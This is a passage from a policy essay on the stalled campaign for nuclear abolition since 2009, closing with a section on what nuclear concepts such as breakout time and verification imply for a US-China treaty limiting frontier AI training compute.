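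Doyle also lists attacks by non-nuclear states on nuclear-armed ones: Egypt and Syria on Israel in 1973, Argentina on the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Iraq on Israel in 1991. Ukraine's seizure of part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 is more striking because Kursk is the home territory of a state with thousands of warheads. These cases count against any claim that deterrence never fails. Tertrais says that only fools would make that claim, and that the nuclear powers merely think keeping the weapons is safer than giving them up.

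The war in Ukraine is also good evidence that nuclear weapons make great powers cautious with each other. NATO governments have armed Ukraine but refused to send troops to fight, partly because they feared nuclear war, and Russia has not bombed the depots in Poland that the weapons pass through. Doyle wrote in 2013 that Russia and the United States had no fundamental conflict and that nuclear weapons played a negligible part in keeping them at peace, which would be much harder to argue today. But the same fear made it safer for Russia to invade Ukraine, so anyone who credits nuclear weapons with peace among the great powers should also blame them in part for the war.

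### The price of deterrence

Doyle mainly objects that governments accept the risk of nuclear war without measuring it. In October 1962 the crew of an American destroyer dropped small charges on a Soviet submarine to make it surface, unaware that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By Doyle's account, the captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo and the political officer agreed, but the brigade commander happened to be aboard and overruled them. Doyle also argues that fear should have stopped Khrushchev from secretly shipping missiles to Cuba, since he knew Washington would oppose it.

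Lowther answers that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and that no American or Russian leader has launched one by mistake. He finds no evidence that the world has relied on luck. The submarine incident is the kind of evidence he says is missing, although historians disagree about some of the details.

Even if nuclear weapons have prevented every world war since 1945, keeping them saves lives on balance only if the risk of nuclear war is small enough. There were two world wars in the 130 years before 1945, or about a 1.5 percent chance each year. Doyle cites an estimate by the scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill nearly a billion people, mostly because smoke would cool the planet and ruin harvests. If a world war today would kill 60 million people and a nuclear war a billion, the expected deaths from each are equal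 when the chance of nuclear war is about 0.09 percent a year. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million, they are equal at about 0.9 percent.

Scientists still disagree about the climate effects. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a war of similar size and found far less cooling. Nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of ten either, so either side can use the calculation to support its case. Doyle wants governments to estimate the risk scenario by scenario, the way regulators require for nuclear power plants, which would at least make officials state their assumptions.

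Tertrais thinks people exaggerate the benefit of escaping the nuclear threat, because Germany, Japan, Bosnia and Rwanda all suffered extreme destruction by other means. Only the German and Japanese examples support him, since most of that destruction happened in a war between great powers. Nuclear weapons did nothing to prevent the slaughter in Bosnia or Rwanda, and nobody expects them to prevent killing of that kind.

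### Whether disarmament slows proliferation

Miller's evidence on proliferation is that the American arsenal was, by his count, 90 percent smaller in 2009 than in 1972, yet in that period India and Pakistan became nuclear powers, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, and Iran came close to one. Brown and Deutch argued that states seek nuclear weapons because of their own security problems. Lowther adds that North Korea and Iran fear American conventional forces more than American warheads. Tertrais calls the supposed link between disarmament and nonproliferation a "belief".

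In 2016 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal over several decades and other states' nuclear behavior, including whether they explored, pursued or acquired the bomb. His result counts against the view that each round of cuts will persuade another government to give up its nuclear ambitions. But the American arsenal had only one size in any given year, so his test relies on a single rise and fall that coincided with the Cold War. The cuts also left thousands of warheads, so he could not test what a real commitment to zero would do. Jeffrey Knopf, reviewing the arguments a few years earlier, concluded that the effect of such cuts probably varies from case to case.

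In the closing essay of their volume, Perkovich and Acton write that informed advocates expect disarmament only to make the many states that don't want the bomb more willing to help with enforcement, not to change the minds of determined proliferators. Schell, who put more hope in this than anyone, thought it unimaginable that Russia and China would let Iran build nuclear weapons while planning to give up their own.

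Perkovich and Acton also ask whether Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would have agreed to join the treaty as non-nuclear states if Washington and Moscow had not been making large cuts. They note that South Africa dismantled its weapons during the same period of arms control. Argentina and Brazil ended their programs mostly for domestic reasons, but Perkovich and Acton think the mood of the time helped. All of these decisions came as the Cold War ended, and its end could have caused both the cuts and the renunciations. Realists have the same difficulty separating causes when they credit nuclear weapons with the long peace.

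Perkovich and Acton have a stronger reply to Miller's dates. North Korea and Iran began their secret programs before the American and Soviet cuts got under way, so the cuts came too late to prevent those decisions. They also quote the Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar, who asks whether Washington's calculations would be unaffected if several rivals in Europe and Asia had nuclear weapons and the United States had none. Washington's calculations obviously would be affected, but this shows only that a state cares whether its rivals have the bomb. It is weak evidence that a state cares whether they have 5,000 warheads or 2,000.

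It is hard to test whether disarmament wins cooperation on enforcement, but one Security Council vote offers some evidence. In June 2010, two months after Obama signed the New START treaty with Russia, the Council voted on new sanctions against Iran. Russia voted in favor, perhaps partly because its relations with Washington had improved. Brazil and Turkey, two of the non-nuclear states that disarmament was supposed to win over, voted against. They had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel deal with Tehran, which evidently mattered more to them than the American cuts.

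Tertrais complains that states without nuclear weapons always ask for "a little more" before they will accept stricter rules. He doubts that their leaders care much about disarmament, because they hardly ever raise it when they meet the head of a nuclear-armed state. Perkovich and Acton report that leaders who were asked privately said they didn't raise it because they expected to be dismissed and had other business to protect. Perkovich and Acton also think cuts cannot satisfy these states while the nuclear powers expect to keep some weapons forever, because the grievance is about inequality. That would explain why past cuts had little effect, but the theory is hard to test without a credible promise of zero.

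### Whether the campaign does harm now

Lowther thinks that steep American cuts would alarm the countries the United States has promised to defend, and that Japan might be the first to build its own bomb. He notes that Britain and France built arsenals partly because they doubted the American promise. He also argues that a smaller American force makes it cheaper for another state to become a nuclear equal. Roberts similarly worried that China might "sprint to parity" as the two largest arsenals shrank.

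The American stockpile has fallen from about 5,100 warheads in 2009 to 3,700, and no ally has built a bomb in that time. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 percent of the public favors building one, but that support has more to do with North Korea's missiles and with doubts that an American president would risk an attack on Los Angeles to defend Seoul. Extra American warheads would do little to remove either. China's buildup fits Roberts's fear better, although it sped up while American and Russian deployed forces were hardly changing.

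Lowther raises a moral objection to small arsenals that deserves more attention from abolitionists. American planners have mostly aimed at missile silos, bomber bases and other military targets, which takes many warheads. With only a few hundred, he argues, they would have to threaten cities. Doyle replies that 50 to 100 weapons would be enough to threaten China, Iran or North Korea with devastation, and that only Russia's force has ever justified thousands. Many of the targets in Russia are nuclear weapons, so a mutual cut would also reduce the number of targets. But with a few hundred warheads on each side, Lowther is probably right that the threat would be mainly against civilians.

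Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, adds that protest puts pressure on elected governments but hardly any on dictators. The Soviet Union understood this and supported Western peace groups, openly and covertly. According to Ford, Moscow counted the campaign that persuaded President Carter to abandon the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, among its greatest successes of this kind. He does not claim that Moscow ran the movement. The imbalance is real, but it is a better argument for insisting on mutual cuts than for giving up on abolition, since a verified treaty would bind dictators too.

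Miller and others also feared that talk of abolition would distract officials from practical work such as keeping bombs away from terrorists. Obama's commitment to zero in his Prague speech seems instead to have encouraged that work, since he announced a summit on nuclear security in the same speech. Governments held four such summits between 2010 and 2016 and removed highly enriched uranium from more than a dozen countries. Lowther's point that 10,000 well-guarded warheads are less dangerous than a single unguarded one is a good argument for this work, whether or not abolition is desirable. Doyle would add that perfect security is impossible and that fewer weapons need fewer guards.

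Doyle thinks keeping the weapons also does harm. When he wrote, the United States spent about $31 billion a year on its nuclear arsenal and $39 billion on diplomacy and foreign aid combined. He argues that every government that praises deterrence gives others a reason to want a deterrent, and that Washington and Moscow could never become real partners while each prepared to destroy the other. Relations between the two have since become so bad for other reasons that this last harm now looks minor.

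### Rejecting the goal or the timetable

Some of these critics would oppose abolition even in a much friendlier world. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made rivals behave, so good relations would be a reason to keep them. Lowther calls abolition utopian and wants the size of the arsenal to follow the threats the country faces, which could mean more warheads or fewer. Joffe and Davis also rejected the goal, as did Brown and Deutch.

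Roberts objects to the timing. He lists the conditions that Perkovich and Acton set, from a settlement over Taiwan to Israeli confidence without the bomb, and finds none of them near. He adds that governments have been trying to build collective security for about a century, with poor results. He warns that abolition without order would be "a recipe for disaster". Yet he thinks governments should work to create the conditions, because people would want to live in a world that met them anyway. Meanwhile, he wants nuclear forces that can deter new dangers, including a revolutionary state that uses nuclear threats to redraw borders.

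Miller falls between the two positions. He writes that the problem lies in "the nature of humankind", which sounds permanent, but also that abolition would become enormously easier if Perkovich and Acton's conditions existed. He also points out that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions general and complete disarmament alongside nuclear disarmament. If nuclear powers may wait for every country to give up its army, they will never have to disarm. Zaluar answers that the International Court of Justice has treated nuclear disarmament as a separate obligation.

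Schell's reply is effective mainly against critics of the timetable. He argues that when planners list obstacles without keeping the reasons for abolition in view, each obstacle becomes a precondition and the list never ends. He wanted the nuclear powers to commit first and then solve problems as they came, the way the Allies planned D-Day. In his view Israel, for example, should compare the dangers of disarming with the danger that its arsenal encourages its neighbors to arm. But the D-Day planners had one supreme commander, whereas nine nuclear-armed states would have to keep agreeing for decades.

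The dispute is partly about whether politics has to improve before arsenals can shrink. Ford says history clearly shows that the easing of the Cold War made the cuts possible, and that the cuts did not end the Cold War. Harald Müller disagrees. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to admit foreign observers to its military maneuvers. He writes that experts recognized a momentous change, but none of them predicted German unification. He thinks the process that followed, in which arms control and politics kept changing each other, made unification possible. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Ford is probably right about the largest cuts, which came later, but the earlier agreements seem to have contributed to the easing of the Cold War.

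Perkovich and Acton found more agreement among their critics than the tone of the essays suggests. Miller and Schell, who disagree about nearly everything else, both treat a settlement among the great powers as a condition of abolition. Roberts accepts disarmament as a way of organizing relations between states, though he doubts they will complete it. Perkovich and Acton also asked governments to have their defense research institutes study what happens when arsenals are small, such as why parity should be dangerous at a few hundred weapons if it was not at many thousands.

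To break the deadlock, Perkovich and Acton, like several of their critics, wanted the United States and Russia to lead with further cuts. They also wanted high-level officials to join the negotiations. They thought Zaluar's plan could help if it reflected wider international opinion. He would reduce the world's arsenals to a few hundred weapons in total and keep them in the background of international politics, which he expected to take at least a decade. People who reject only the timetable for abolition could support that, because it leaves the last step undecided. Lowther could not, since he already considered 1,000 American warheads an arbitrary number. He offered to cooperate with abolitionists only on safer command systems and better guards.

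## Why the movement for abolition lost momentum after 2009

Seventeen years after Obama's Prague speech, the world still has more than 12,000 nuclear weapons, far from the few hundred that Zaluar proposed. Leaders still praise the goal of abolition. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, although China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2009. Hardly anyone now expects governments to act on such statements, and observers disagree about why.

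### From New START to no treaty

The first year after Prague went well. In April 2010 Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. In May the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a plan of 64 actions. The Senate approved New START that December by 71 votes to 26. To win over the 13 Republicans who voted for it, Obama had promised to spend heavily on the weapons laboratories and to replace aging missiles, submarines and bombers.

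President Obama sought further cuts in Berlin in June 2013, saying the United States could safely reduce its deployed warheads by up to a third, to a little over 1,000, and that he wanted to negotiate the reduction with Russia. Russian officials replied that other nuclear powers should join any new talks and that American missile defenses stood in the way. Russia annexed Crimea the following March. The two countries extended New START for five years in 2021 but have agreed on no further cuts. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty a year later.

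New START expired on February 5, 2026. Over its 15 years the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), and for much of that time they inspected each other's bases. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. President Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump wanted a better treaty that included China, which refuses to negotiate because it has far fewer warheads.

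Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. When the six months ended in August, a source told the newspaper Kommersant that Washington and Moscow were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in more proposals. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention a treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

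The conferences that review the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years or so also stopped producing agreements. In 2015 the United States blocked the final text over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without a vote. As the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) recounts, the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, then asked for at least a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation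 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional dispute, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such disputes. The problem is probably harder to fix than this suggests. By the last day of the 2026 conference, the drafters had removed a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran alone hides the draft's shortcomings. Without the Iran dispute, governments might have adopted a text, but it would have committed the nuclear powers to very little.

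### Rivalry and the timing of the cuts

Ford argues that the return of rivalry is enough to explain the loss of momentum. In this account, Washington and Moscow could cut their arsenals after the Cold War because they saw each other as partners, but the optimism faded as Russia and China set out to overturn the international order and built up their nuclear forces. NTI, which Sam Nunn co-founded, takes a similar view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its *Risky Business*, written after the 2026 review, argues that the political conditions that made the treaty possible no longer exist.

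The dates fit this explanation only in part. The American government has published the size of its stockpile for each September.

| Period | Warheads at start | Warheads at end | Average cut per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 10,526 | 5,113 | 677 |
| 2009–2013 | 5,113 | 4,804 | 77 |
| 2013–2017 | 4,804 | 3,822 | 246 |
| 2017–2020 | 3,822 | 3,750 | 24 |

Most of the cuts in the first period came under George W. Bush, who never endorsed abolition. Reductions nearly stopped in the four years after Obama's 2009 Prague speech, before Russia seized Crimea, and sped up again when relations with Russia were worse. Obama could retire warheads that his military no longer needed without asking Russia or the Senate. Hostility did not prevent that, but it made a new treaty much harder to reach.

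Bitter rivals can still agree to treaties. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed the first limits on long-range missiles in Moscow, two weeks after he had mined a North Vietnamese harbor that Soviet ships were using. New START survived Russia's annexation of Crimea. Rivalry therefore better explains the failure to approach zero, which requires far more trust, than the absence of any limits at all.

There are also more rivals to satisfy than in 1972. Washington wants China's weapons included in the next treaty, and Moscow has long wanted Britain's and France's counted. Suppose the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia on as many as the United States, Britain and France together. China has 620 warheads, and Britain and France together have 595, so the United States would need 620 more than Russia, and Russia would need 595 more than the United States.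 No treaty could meet both demands. Neither government has officially adopted such a rule, but each has moved some way toward it.

### The price of ratification

The slowdown before Crimea is easier to explain by American domestic politics. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and to win them for New START in 2010, the Obama administration committed to rebuilding the arsenal that the treaty limited. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernizing American nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over 30 years. The Navy expects to keep the submarines it is now building in service into the 2080s, decades after the end of the treaty, which lasted 15 years.

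In January 2010 the campaign's own leaders, Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn, argued in another *Wall Street Journal* article that the United States had to invest more in its weapons laboratories as its arsenal shrank. Their argument was reasonable, because a country with fewer weapons has more reason to care whether each one works. But it also allowed senators to support the investment while treating the rest of the campaign's program as optional. Obama never asked the Senate to vote on the test-ban treaty, though he had promised in Prague to seek its ratification.

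It is hard to say what Obama should have done instead. Without the bargain, he would probably have had no treaty, and so no inspections in Russia. Ford argues that American arms control has generally worked best when presidents put security and deterrence first, which is roughly what Obama did in 2010.

Senate politics also cannot explain what happened outside the United States. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* reports that all five recognized nuclear powers are now modernizing their arsenals rather than reducing them. Neither Putin nor Xi has had to bargain with an independent legislature. The Senate bargain explains American caution between 2010 and 2013 well, but it explains little of what has happened since 2014.

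### A campaign without a public

Retired statesmen led the campaign of 2007, but most of the public shared their goal. In a poll of 21 countries published in December 2008, an average of 76 percent favored an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons on a timetable. But few people voted or protested over the issue. In June 1982 perhaps a million people had marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and no comparable protest followed the Prague speech.

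Several recent studies describe the public as complacent. Carlson and Tilemann (2025), in *Nuclear Arms Control in Crisis*, say that both citizens and political leaders have been complacent since the end of the Cold War. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, in its *Nuclear Complacency Report 2025* (2025), criticizes "passive acceptance of a new arms race" and calls the complacency a puzzle.

If the public was already indifferent before 2007, its indifference cannot explain why the campaign rose and then fell, but it may explain why dropping the issue did politicians so little harm. A president who abandoned a popular tax cut would face a backlash at the next election, but Obama faced none for letting the Berlin proposal lapse.

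Ford doubts that protest would have helped. He identifies two times when American leaders seriously considered abolition, in the plans of 1946 and in the years between the end of the Cold War and the Prague speech, and says a mass movement produced neither. He leaves out the 1986 Reykjavik summit, which came a few years after the largest antinuclear protests in American history. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before those protests, so the summit does not prove that protest works, but anyone who claims that protest never matters has to account for it.

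Fear has not revived the movement either. Ford notes that periods of nuclear tension have often set off protest in democracies, but he also quotes the historian Lawrence Wittner's admission that disarmament loses appeal as people feel more threatened. The European protesters of the early 1980s were mostly objecting to new American missiles that their own governments had agreed to host, but people who mainly fear an adversary's weapons are more likely to want protection. *Navigating the new nuclear map*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes "tenacious public support" for acquiring or sharing nuclear weapons in countries such as South Korea and Poland, so a public campaign for abolition might fail there.

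### Thin answers on enforcement

If Perkovich and Acton were right that governments would not begin serious disarmament until somebody had worked out the last step, advocates who skipped over enforcement share the blame for the stall. Governments also did more work on verification than on enforcement. In 2014 the State Department and NTI started a partnership of more than 25 countries to study how inspectors could confirm that warheads had been dismantled. The partnership did not take up how governments should respond to cheating.

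There is little sign that fear of breakout from zero slowed the movement. In 2010, Republican senators wanted money for the laboratories and no limits on missile defense. Russia's objections in 2013 concerned missile defense and the other nuclear powers. Neither dispute was about breakout, and a cut from 1,550 deployed warheads to 1,000 would have left both countries with plenty of weapons to deter a cheater.

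In 2019 Ford, then an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, brought about 40 governments together in Washington to discuss what would have to change in world politics before the nuclear powers could disarm. Many disarmament advocates suspected that the talks were a way to delay. The talks have not led to any reductions, but they are a poor test of the approach because relations among the great powers were getting worse at the time. Better answers on enforcement would matter most to governments that were close to zero, and no nuclear power has reached that point.

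### The humanitarian campaign

While the United States and Russia were failing to agree on new cuts, many other governments and activists turned their attention to the harm nuclear weapons would do to people. The 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had expressed deep concern about the human consequences of any use, and Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. All five recognized nuclear powers stayed away from the first two, and of the five only the United States and Britain officially attended the third. In 2017, 122 governments voted for the prohibition treaty. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join.

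Support for a ban took shape at the Vienna conference in December 2014, after Russia had already turned down the Berlin proposal and seized Crimea. This timing suggests that the campaign for a ban did not draw effort away from practical steps, although some officials in nuclear-armed countries say it did. Frustration with the nuclear powers was a large part of why governments supported the ban.

The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons divided supporters of abolition. In October 2016 Obama's diplomats urged NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations, and nearly all the allies stayed away when the talks began. Countries such as Germany and Japan, which support disarmament but rely on American nuclear weapons, had been the most likely go-betweens with the nuclear powers. After 2017 they had to defend their refusal to sign the treaty. Geo News reported that Seth Shelden of the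 International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which led the campaign for the treaty, blamed the failure of the 2026 review on a "small handful of nuclear-armed states" and certain of their allies.

### The 2025 reassessment

George Perkovich returned to the subject in 2025 with Fumihiko Yoshida and Michiru Nishida, both of Nagasaki University. They treat abolition as blocked for now and want nuclear-armed rivals to stabilize their competition first. They argue that preventing nuclear war requires nations to focus more on politics than on the numbers or qualities of weapons, and complain that many people in nuclear policy do the opposite.

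The change since 2008 is partly in emphasis. Perkovich and Acton also set political conditions for abolition, such as stability over Taiwan, but they thought governments could work on verification and enforcement in the meantime, and that this would make abolition more believable. Those conditions have since become harder to meet. In 2025 the immediate task is to keep the United States, Russia and China from fighting one another, and the safeguards of a disarmed world are a problem for later.

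Perkovich still wants abolition, and in one respect his version now requires less political change than those of some other advocates. In the last stage of the 2025 scheme, "disarmed" competition, states would still compete, whereas Harald Müller's concert of powers would have required its members to stop seeking advantage over one another in a crisis.

Many abolitionists reject this order of work. ICAN sees the weapons themselves as the problem and thinks the world should ban them first, much as most governments banned land mines in 1997 without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. In an editorial in *NPT News in Review* (2026), which the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom published during the 2026 conference, Ray Acheson likewise insisted that "we can still prevent the nuclear fire". On this view, governments that wait for calmer politics will wait forever, and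 a strong taboo can make the weapons less appealing even where rivalry continues.

The land-mine treaty is now a less encouraging precedent for nuclear abolition. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left it since late 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. If small democracies can abandon a ban on mines out of that fear, it is hard to see why a taboo would persuade a government to go without nuclear weapons when it thinks it needs them to survive.

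Trying to stabilize the arms race before pursuing abolition also has a discouraging record. The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range missiles by treaty in 1972, but the number of warheads worldwide kept rising until the mid-1980s. The first treaty to eliminate nuclear missiles came in 1987, once the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to end the arms race rather than manage it.

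## What carries over to deep mutual restraint on frontier AI, and what does not

Rival states may soon face the problem of nuclear abolition again with artificial intelligence. Some researchers want the United States and China to accept deep AI restraint for a time, meaning a mutual, verified limit that holds rival states well below the AI capability they could build.

The limit would apply to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Companies train these models by using thousands of specialized chips to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. People who want restraint mostly fear superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, because its makers might be unable to control it.

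### Proposals and talks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is below today's frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit to train. States could keep using models that already exist.

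The treaty would also track AI chips and ban research that advances toward superintelligence. It would last until the dangers were under control, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both the United States and China might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

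The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a less drastic "Plan A" that would delay superintelligence to 2040. As Gan (2026) summarizes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two governments would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls the plan "basically just an arms control deal". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, expects AI to go on transforming the economy in the meantime. According to Semafor, people who want faster development dismissed the fears behind the plan.

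In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators in the companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation, which fall well short of a treaty limit. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

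Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less than deep mutual restraint. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese text uses "AI", as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share ways of testing models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

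The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on what AI either country may build. After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement is in no written statement. Trump also said his government opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two countries are still quarrelling over American chip exports and that their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

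### Doubts about the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also hard to detect, and AI is developing quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Hiroshima showed what the bomb did, but governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is.

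Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if it doesn't provide a model to copy. Nuclear strategists have precise terms for rivalry under great danger, and governments can learn from their failures what to avoid. The 1946 plans for international control also make equally ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss. One warning she reports is that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, so rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that does the same.

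This is a good reason to study the two subjects together, but it is little help in judging whether any particular arrangement would work. That depends on whether the nuclear concepts describe the same problems in AI, and some do so much better than others.

### Breakout time and a moving threshold

The nearest AI equivalent of breakout time is the time between deciding to break the limit and having a model capable enough to upset the balance between rivals. Nobody knows how capable that model would have to be.

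With enough chips, the computing would be quick. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Their treaty would let nobody keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At the lower speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A commercial data center with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours, and could reach 10²⁶ in 12 days.

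A training run of 10²⁴ operations would not produce a superintelligence, since models trained with more computation already exist. A government would also need time to collect data, work out better methods and test the result, just as a state with enriched uranium still has to build the bomb. But if a treaty leaves the data centers running, the training run itself could be done very quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

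The threshold itself is a bigger problem. Negotiators can define an assembled nuclear weapon, despite some awkward borderline cases, and better software will not cut the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA watches for to 8 kilograms within a year. Computing operations measure only the effort that goes into a model, and the number needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year, according to the trend that Scher and colleagues cite.

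If that continued under their treaty, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce what now takes 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s could do the smaller run in a week, without approval or monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold. Eventually people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They therefore want to ban research into such improvements as well as large runs.

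Finke (2026) similarly argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if a treaty only caps computing power, development would continue through better data and algorithms. Such a cap therefore only slows development, however low negotiators set it.

### Latent capacity

A country that closes its weapons plants loses equipment and tacit knowledge every year, so its breakout time tends to lengthen. AI know-how would decay much less, because a trained model is a file. A copy from before the treaty would work just as well ten years later, and companies can store the training code with it. Some skills would still fade, since running a huge training job presumably takes experience that isn't written down, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. But AI systems increasingly do this work. Gan starts his analysis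 of a pause at the point where a model can automate machine learning engineering. A government that paused there would keep a model that could still do the work after its human researchers retired.

Schelling could imagine hiding a bomb's worth of plutonium in his freezer. A frontier model would fit on a few disk drives, and a thief could copy it and leave the original in place. Hatz reports that specialists who compare chips to uranium name this as one limit of the comparison, because others can use a model's weights once they are released, which has no real equivalent with nuclear material.

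Restraint on AI would also require giving up more than nuclear restraint does. Several states rejected binding limits even on enrichment, although they could buy reactor fuel abroad. AI is used mainly for civilian purposes, and the same chips train models and run them for customers. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing losses on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. It would also create new means of surveillance that an authoritarian government could abuse, although they think a race to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom.

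These costs depend on where the limit is set. Existing models would keep working under either plan, so a ban on new kinds of reactor is a closer nuclear parallel than the closure of every power plant. But governments would give up gains that are uncertain and perhaps enormous. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that the economy might double every year even during a slowdown. If he is right, a state that broke out would gain wealth as well as power.

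### Verification

The nuclear idea that transfers best is to control the ingredient that is hardest to get. AI chips are expensive and specialized, few companies can make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Mauricio Baker, in one of the works Hatz reviews, concludes that inspectors could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI limits to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons, if they focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance.

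Large data centers may also be easier to find than centrifuge plants. The largest ones draw about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a big city. Finke cites four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far and 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt site. A centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

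But a secret project might not need a large site. About 3,200 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in a year, a hundred times the proposed ceiling. The chips would cost about $100 million at the prices Scher and colleagues give, and they would draw only a few megawatts. Chips also emit no radiation, so inspectors might miss a hidden store even when they were close to it.

Governments would therefore have to find the chips that already exist, much as they would have to account for old plutonium. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding some. They argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, so old chips would matter even if they soon became a negligible share of the total.

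The advice to declare warheads early also carries over. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, but think governments may build some as they recognize the stakes. A count of chips would be more believable now than after five years of secret construction. Unlike plutonium, which lasts for millennia, undeclared chips would wear out or become outdated, though better algorithms would make the surviving ones more useful.

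Software research has no comparable ingredient to count. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They would also restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden work. Because one undetected improvement in training could make an AI treaty's limits on chips too loose, the treaty would depend on the kind of search that nuclear inspectors find hardest.

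### Hedging

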